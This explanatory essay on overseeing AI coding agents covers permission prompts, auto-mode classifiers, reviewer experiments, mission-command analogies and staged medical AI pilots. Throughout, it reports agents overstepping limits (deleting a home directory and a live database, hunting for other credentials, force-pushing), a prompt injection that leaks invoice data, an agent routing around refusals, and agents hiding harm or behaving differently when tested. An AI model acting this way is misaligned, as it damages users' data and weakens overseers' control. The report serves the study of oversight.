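Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from real use in May and June 2026. All of them had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

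These percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged, as well as on how many went wrong. In an invented example, people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each mode cause serious harm. The safety systems flag all the harmful sessions, but they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions. The harmful share of flagged sessions is then 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe.

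People also choose which mode to use, and if many engineers approve actions by hand only on live infrastructure, as Kunsman does at Gusto, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because the work is riskier. A manual session may also include commands that nobody saw because a broad rule set by the user allowed them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer, but it shows that manual approval often fails to prevent serious harm.

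### When reviewers do better

People caught far more bad actions in two experiments by researchers outside Anthropic. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The figure rises to about 68% without one of them, a phone call to confirm a flight, which most of these participants approved and many people might welcome.

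Another group saw only ten prompts because an AI model had approved the other eight actions, all of which the task required. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so seeing fewer prompts didn't appear to make people more careful. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about developers who answer hundreds.

A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were prompted about, or 67%. Overall, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who had to approve or reject every action. Yan can't explain why they approved so much, but "ask" may feel cautious even though it only postpones the decision.

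*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better information helps reviewers. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

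Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
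| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Spelling out the combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The extra information also takes time to read. At 100 requests a day, a reviewer would spend about 27 minutes with the simplest display and 55 minutes with the last one. Anthropic says prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, so many developers might start skimming the better display too.

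Even with the simplest display, reviewers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, a much higher share than with the prompts in Anthropic's experiment. The most likely reason is that bad requests were common, making up half of the requests in this experiment and 39% in Yan's, and the participants had nothing to do except review. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session while trying to get coding work done. That is closer to ordinary work, where an agent is nearly always right and the user has another job to finish. The two smaller experiments probably show how well people can review requests when they are paying attention, while Anthropic's is a better guide to how often people pay attention.

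### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users tend to let agents run without approving each action, but they also interrupt them more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The more experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between a user's instruction and the point where it stops.

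Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. In the terms used for weapons, people move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. That could be sensible if most turns go well, but the interruption rate would also be low if nobody were watching.

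Most interruptions seem to be ordinary steering. According to Anthropic's classification, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action isn't listed separately among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

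People's behaviour may also have changed for reasons other than experience. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's default at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

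Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a human to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its February data can't establish this because they don't measure how often either style of oversight prevented harm. The August experiment is better evidence. Still, a person who watches instead of approving each action has to notice a problem and react in time. The admiral's staff failed to do this in the Red Sea, and an agent can delete a folder before a person can read the command.

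Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they oversee agents, allowing them to choose several answers. About 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52% check the result once it has finished, and 40% let it run with little active monitoring. When a permission request appears, 48% said they read it carefully, 34% skim it and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are, so they are probably less careful than they reported.

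Several interviewees blamed deadlines. One described having three hours to deliver something and thinking, "I'm not going to read anything". A manager who sets such a deadline weakens the check without changing any rule about approval. Such deadlines may be the most direct way command culture affects permission prompts, since an employee who can safely ask for another hour is freer to read each prompt and refuse.

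Prompts do show the user what the agent is doing, a benefit that counts of refused commands leave out. Another interviewee found the individual permission messages easy to understand but, after bypassing them, was no longer sure what the agent was doing. Detailed command similarly lets commanders see what their subordinates are doing.

### Lost files and unreadable prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 products between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, the agent had caused confirmed harm. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

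The user's review was one of the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt hadn't given enough information to judge the request. For example, an agent may ask to run a project's setup script, which looks routine, but approving the request allows whatever code is inside the script. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because it names the command without showing what the command will do to the user's files.

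The 80 reports are weak evidence that automatic approval is especially dangerous. They make up 28% of the total, and Anthropic found that a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with prompts bypassed. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure covers only one product, but it gives little reason to think that people who approve automatically are overrepresented among the reports. Public reports also leave out the cases in which someone read a prompt, refused it and lost nothing, so they show how approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

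The reports are more useful for judging whether people can rely on reviewing an agent's work afterwards. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, some loss was permanent, such as personal files without a backup or work the user hadn't yet saved to the project's history. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% affected something outside the project, where a programmer's usual tools for undoing changes often don't work. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead.

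These cases are the best argument for some approval in advance. In most of the reports that mention the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so the user could not have relied on it to report the problem. But somebody who approves hundreds of harmless commands in order to catch the one with the tilde may well miss it. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands, yet the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Checking one important change that you expect to be risky is a different task from approving another command after clicking "yes" fifty times that afternoon.

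### Do people read plans more carefully?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One explanation is that people pay more attention to plans. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), abstract plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information, while a raw one-line command gives the least. Users also make most of the planning decisions themselves, so they probably have a view on whether a plan is right.

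The other explanation is that plans are easier to disagree with. Suppose an agent proposes to repair an online shop's checkout page by rewriting the whole page. The plan may be safe, but the owner may want a smaller change, and rejecting the plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't built anything yet. A request to run the shop's tests gives the owner less to disagree with. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands differ from what users want, users who review both with equal care would produce exactly the published rates.

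Both explanations are probably partly true. Users reject two in five plans, so many of them must be reading the plans instead of approving them by reflex. But they may be checking whether a plan suits them rather than whether it is dangerous. To find out, researchers could hide a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic's experiment did with a command, and count how many people reject it. Even a careful reader would miss some harm, because an agent can delete the wrong folder while following a sensible plan.

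Rejecting a plan may still have a clearer effect than refusing a command. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from the coding agent Codex while fixing a fault. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the earlier refusals. Agents often have another way to do the same thing. In 77 of the reports Zhong and colleagues studied, limits on an agent's built-in tools failed because they didn't cover shell commands, which could read, change or delete the same files.

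Refusing a command may not stop the agent from doing what the user objected to. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords may still want it to finish the task without those passwords, or may want it to give up any approach that needs a password.

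## Can agents be commanded by intent, with checks only at chosen points?

A user who tells an agent to abandon a whole approach, instead of rejecting a single command the agent proposes, commands much as Grant commanded Sherman. The user states a purpose and a limit and lets the agent choose the method. If agents could work reliably from such instructions, people could check their work only at a few chosen points.

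### Agents as subordinates

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop treating agents as tools and put them under human commanders. An agent would receive a mission and the commander's intent, work out the method, and keep working when the commander is out of reach. Commanders would own every authority and every risk. Nichols reasons that an order does not make an agent answerable for the result the way it does a human subordinate.

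Commanders would first need a way to understand what their agents can do. They would then use that knowledge to express their intent, and they would build trust by observing how the agents perform when cut off from command.

Nichols's evidence comes from a hobby. Nichols has led a force of agents since 2023 and now runs dozens of them from a Maryland basement. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers hoard it. By Nichols's account, agents can follow a standing purpose without constant instructions. But the worst likely result is a bad purchase, and Nichols built the whole force, so the experience is weak evidence about agents that handle weapons or a payroll.

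### Do agents meet the conditions?

Mission command depends on competence, shared understanding, mutual trust and subordinates who answer for what they do. Agents are strongest on competence, but an agent that can do a hard task may still fail an easy one, whereas an officer who can plan a river crossing can almost certainly count trucks. Nichols cites results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

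Nichols therefore wants to qualify agents task by task, much as armed forces certify people for particular duties. This is sensible, but six attempts are too few for a dangerous task. A model that succeeds only 61% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

Shared understanding is a bigger problem. Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour, and several entries begin with an ordinary request. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

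Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent understands the goal but takes initiative the user wouldn't approve. In another case, an agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials it could use. An army might praise a lieutenant who found the bridge destroyed and borrowed some boats. But the lieutenant has years of training in which departures from a plan a commander will accept, while the agent has a few sentences from the user and whatever it can read.

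Human commanders and subordinates have to trust each other, because a subordinate who fears blame won't act. Agents don't seem to need that reassurance, so only the commander needs good grounds for trust. Observing how agents behave while out of contact could provide those grounds, but nobody could stop a mistake in the meantime. It would be safer to do this in a copy of the real system, but some models can tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour there may not carry over to real work.

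Nichols assigns all answerability to the commander. This rules out blaming the machine, but it may also mean blaming people for things they couldn't control. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, commanders are morally responsible only if they have enough power and knowledge to reduce the risk. Nobody can follow every step of dozens of agents. A commander can fairly answer for what the agents could access, what limits they had and which tests they had passed, provided the commander made those choices. In many organizations, a central team or the software's developer makes them instead.

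### Where to put the checks

If an agent is good at choosing methods but unreliable about limits, people can let it choose most of its methods but make the decisions themselves where a misunderstanding would do the most harm.

Human overseers can start by approving a plan. Correcting a misunderstanding takes little work at this stage, and Claude Code's users already reject 39% of its plans. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a design in which one agent divides a task into steps and other agents carry them out. The steps give a reviewer a specific plan to read. But later steps often depend on what the agents find, so somebody has to decide how far the agents may depart from the plan without new approval.

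People can also reserve irreversible actions for themselves. Huang and Zhou describe an "approval gate" that classifies each action by whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it could do. It refuses anything on a forbidden list, allows anything on a harmless list, and sends everything else to a person. It applies the forbidden list first, so a careless permission can't override a prohibition. Classifying actions is still difficult. Deleting a file is reversible if the backup works, but a company may not find out that the backup has failed until after the deletion.

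Another safeguard is to set limits before the agent starts. Huang and Zhou recommend several layers, such as isolating the agent's files, restricting its network access, and capping its requests and spending. A $200 spending cap holds even if everyone has misjudged the agent. But tight limits also stop useful work. Huang and Zhou offer a vocabulary for such designs and apply it to four industries, but they don't measure how many mistakes each design prevents.

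The limits set on agents also tend to loosen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users set boundaries. Each click on "always allow" loosens a boundary, and none of the products had a systematic way to tighten it again. The paper attributes the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to an overly broad configuration that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

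Fourteen of the products let users write policies. Many of these policies are in ordinary language and rely solely on the agent to comply, which the paper describes as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". A commander's statement of intent has the same weakness if nothing else constrains the subordinate. Intent can guide what an agent tries to do, but a hard limit has to be enforced from outside the agent.

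### Three hundred actions

Suppose an agent needs 300 actions to move a shop's customer records to a new system. Approving every action, at 20 seconds each, would take the owner 100 minutes. She could instead approve only the plan and the four steps that can't be undone, such as emailing the customers and deleting the old records. At five minutes each, these five decisions would take 25 minutes. She would save 75 minutes and have 15 times as long for each decision, but she wouldn't check the other actions individually.

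| What the owner does | Her time | What she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all 300 actions | 100 minutes | A dangerous command among many harmless ones, and harm that builds up over several steps |
| Approves the plan and four irreversible steps | 25 minutes | A harmful action among the other 296, including any departure from the plan |
| Does the same, and has software check the other 296 | 25 minutes, plus any requests the software passes on | Actions that look authorized but aren't |

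The 25-minute scheme is safer only if she chose the four steps well. Suppose she catches 13.6% of dangerous actions when she has to approve every action, as Anthropic's testers did, and 75% (a guess) when she studies an action for five minutes. Leaving aside anything she notices in the plan, the shorter scheme catches more dangerous actions only if more than about 18% of them are among the steps she reserved.

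The agent might, for example, copy the customers' addresses to a test server that outsiders can read. The owner may not have reserved that step for her approval, because she can delete the copy later. But deleting it won't help if a stranger has already read the addresses, so she might have done better to click through all 300 prompts.

### A deputy for the routine work

Claude Code's auto mode is a real version of the software in the table's last row. It works like a deputy who approves requests on the user's behalf. Anthropic divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

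1. The agent may take actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends the very broad rules that many users have written, since these would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
2. The agent may edit files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse those edits.
3. An AI model called a classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, requests to other services and changes to files outside the project.

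The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. It also has more than 20 standing prohibitions, such as bans on mass deletion and turning off security logs. Organizations can edit these, add exceptions, and list the systems they trust, but Anthropic keeps some control over what the classifier approves because it writes the instructions for interpreting what a user has authorized.

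The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it checks the action again with more careful reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions from its employees' sessions and on simulated attempts to steal data.

| | Quick check alone | Quick check, then careful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
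| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data thefts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If the shop's 296 remaining actions were all harmless, the quick check alone would wrongly stop about 25 of them, and the full process about one. But the careful reasoning in the full process also reverses some correct refusals. Anthropic's choice makes sense for a programmer who would otherwise turn off every check. For a live payment system, it might be worth accepting 25 interruptions to miss fewer dangerous actions.

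The 17% also represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes submitted for colleagues to review). The agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of those changes and can destroy other people's work. The classifier treated the vague request to tidy up as permission. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions but hasn't found a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

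The agent and its deputy thus both lack a shared understanding of how far a request goes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that requests are often imprecise, and that even a perfect model can't recover information the user never supplied. The paper also says that none of the 21 products relies on an AI model alone to decide whether an action is safe, which is hard to reconcile with auto mode. But it is right about the missing information. The user could supply some of it by adding "but don't rewrite its history", much as a commander states limits along with a purpose.

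When the classifier refuses an action, it returns a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and calls the user. If no user is available, it ends the session. At the 0.4% false refusal rate, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 false refusals, so a session that reaches the 20-refusal limit probably deserves review. However, the software counts only refusals, so a force-push that the classifier wrongly allows doesn't count toward either limit.

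### Approving a consequence

Even a well-chosen checkpoint can fail if the reviewer sees the action but not what it would do. Hossain and colleagues propose asking people to approve the consequence instead. Their display quotes the user's original limits, shows the exact action, and states the combined effect of that action and earlier steps, with links to the evidence. In the invoice example, it would show that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, although the user allowed only totals. The reviewer still decides whether that breaks the rule.

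After statistical adjustment, reviewers approved an estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with this display than with a chronological log of the same facts, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The display didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display.

The software behind the display, which records what the agent actually does and traces which data went into each file, produced a clearer result. Hossain and colleagues also let it block actions without asking anyone, and tested it with two small AI models.

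| | Unsafe tasks that caused harm, of 120 | Safe tasks completed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| First model, no blocking | 52 | 104 |
| First model, with blocking | 6 | 100 |
| Second model, no blocking | 58 | 110 |
| Second model, with blocking | 7 | 106 |

Much of this success came from giving the software the user's limits. In a separate test, the full software detected 86% of the violations that built up over several steps. Without the user's limits, it detected only 38% and raised more false alarms. Stating limits explicitly evidently helps software check agents, even if the agents don't always respect those limits.

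The results also depend on complete records. When the researchers withheld some of them, detection of these gradual violations fell to 64%, and the agent completed only about 77% of its safe tasks because the software blocked whatever it couldn't assess. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these uncertain cases to a person, along with a note of what is missing. A reviewer would then see a few hard cases instead of hundreds of easy ones, but someone able to resolve them has to be available.

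### When agents command other agents

An agent can also delegate parts of a task to other agents, which creates a chain of command inside the software. A subordinate agent gets its instructions from the agent above it, so everything it does can look authorized even if the user never asked for it. Auto mode therefore checks each assignment before it is handed over, when the classifier can still compare it with the user's own words, and checks again when the subordinate agent returns its work.

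In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of organizing teams of agents. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In a centralized team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the task until they agree. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system simply joins their answers. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets its members talk to each other.

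| Structure | Tasks completed | "Trace-level error amplification" |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column shows the extra computation caused by coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the agents' work. It doesn't count wrong answers, so the 17.2 for independent teams doesn't mean they made 17 times as many mistakes, nor does the lower figure mean a central coordinator cut this to about four. The independent teams are also a poor model of mission command, because their members never talk to each other or to a leader.

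Kim and colleagues' more direct measure shows that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The overall completion rates suggest even smaller differences for every team except the independent one. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification on its own didn't significantly predict performance.

Performance depended more on the task than on whether a coordinator directed the agents or they discussed the work among themselves. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide among agents, centralized teams did 81% better than a single agent and decentralized teams 75% better. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent. This fits Hill and Niemi's view that how far to centralize should depend on the situation. Extra agents also tended to lower performance once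 a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, and today's models are much stronger than the ones in this study.

Hybrid teams, which mixed the two styles, had coordination failures such as conflicting assignments at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams and 3.2% in decentralized ones. In a test on web research, Kim and colleagues also found that a centralized team gained more from capable subordinates than from a capable coordinator. That result seems to favor mission command, but no human supervised any of these teams. A central coordinator might give a human overseer one place to look, or it might omit from its summaries the mistake that the overseer needed to see.

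### Latitude earned in stages

Armies let officers earn latitude gradually, and Utah is trying something similar with AI that prescribes medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians oversee the AI in three stages. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, physicians review the AI's recommendation for each of the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, they review prescriptions after the AI issues them, and oversight loosens further after that.

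The pilot also sets limits in advance. The AI handles only mild to moderate acne, and a clinician must handle any medicine that isn't applied to the skin. The company reports to the state each month on how many patients it has served and what outcomes it has observed. Acne is a sensible place to start because patients can usually stop using a cream that doesn't suit them.

A hundred patients is still a small sample for detecting serious errors. If the AI averaged one serious error per 100 patients, it would have a 37% chance of making none in the first stage. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could make up for the small sample if those cases resembled real patients.

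An earlier Utah pilot has a longer probation. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. An AI with the same error rate would have only an 8% chance of handling 250 patients without a serious error. These calculations assume the physicians catch every error, which is optimistic if they see the AI's answer before forming their own.

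Doctronic's first five months of results suggest that its AI generally agreed with physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But the sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians judged the AI. The state has since begun an independent review. Doctronic's Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the doctors had formal authority and the AI probably had much of the real authority, even at the strictest stage.

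People can also disagree about who has the right to grant this latitude. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that on 20 April the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued the next day, acknowledged that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The pilot continued. The head of Utah's AI office told KSL that members of the board had helped develop the acne pilot.

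The stages that KSL describes only loosen control, whereas a commander can take latitude back. Companies also face a problem that armies don't, because a company can replace its AI model overnight, while an officer who earned a general's trust in March is still the same person in June. The new model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well, as Claude Mythos Preview did on the ten-second task, so arguably it should start again with the first hundred patients.
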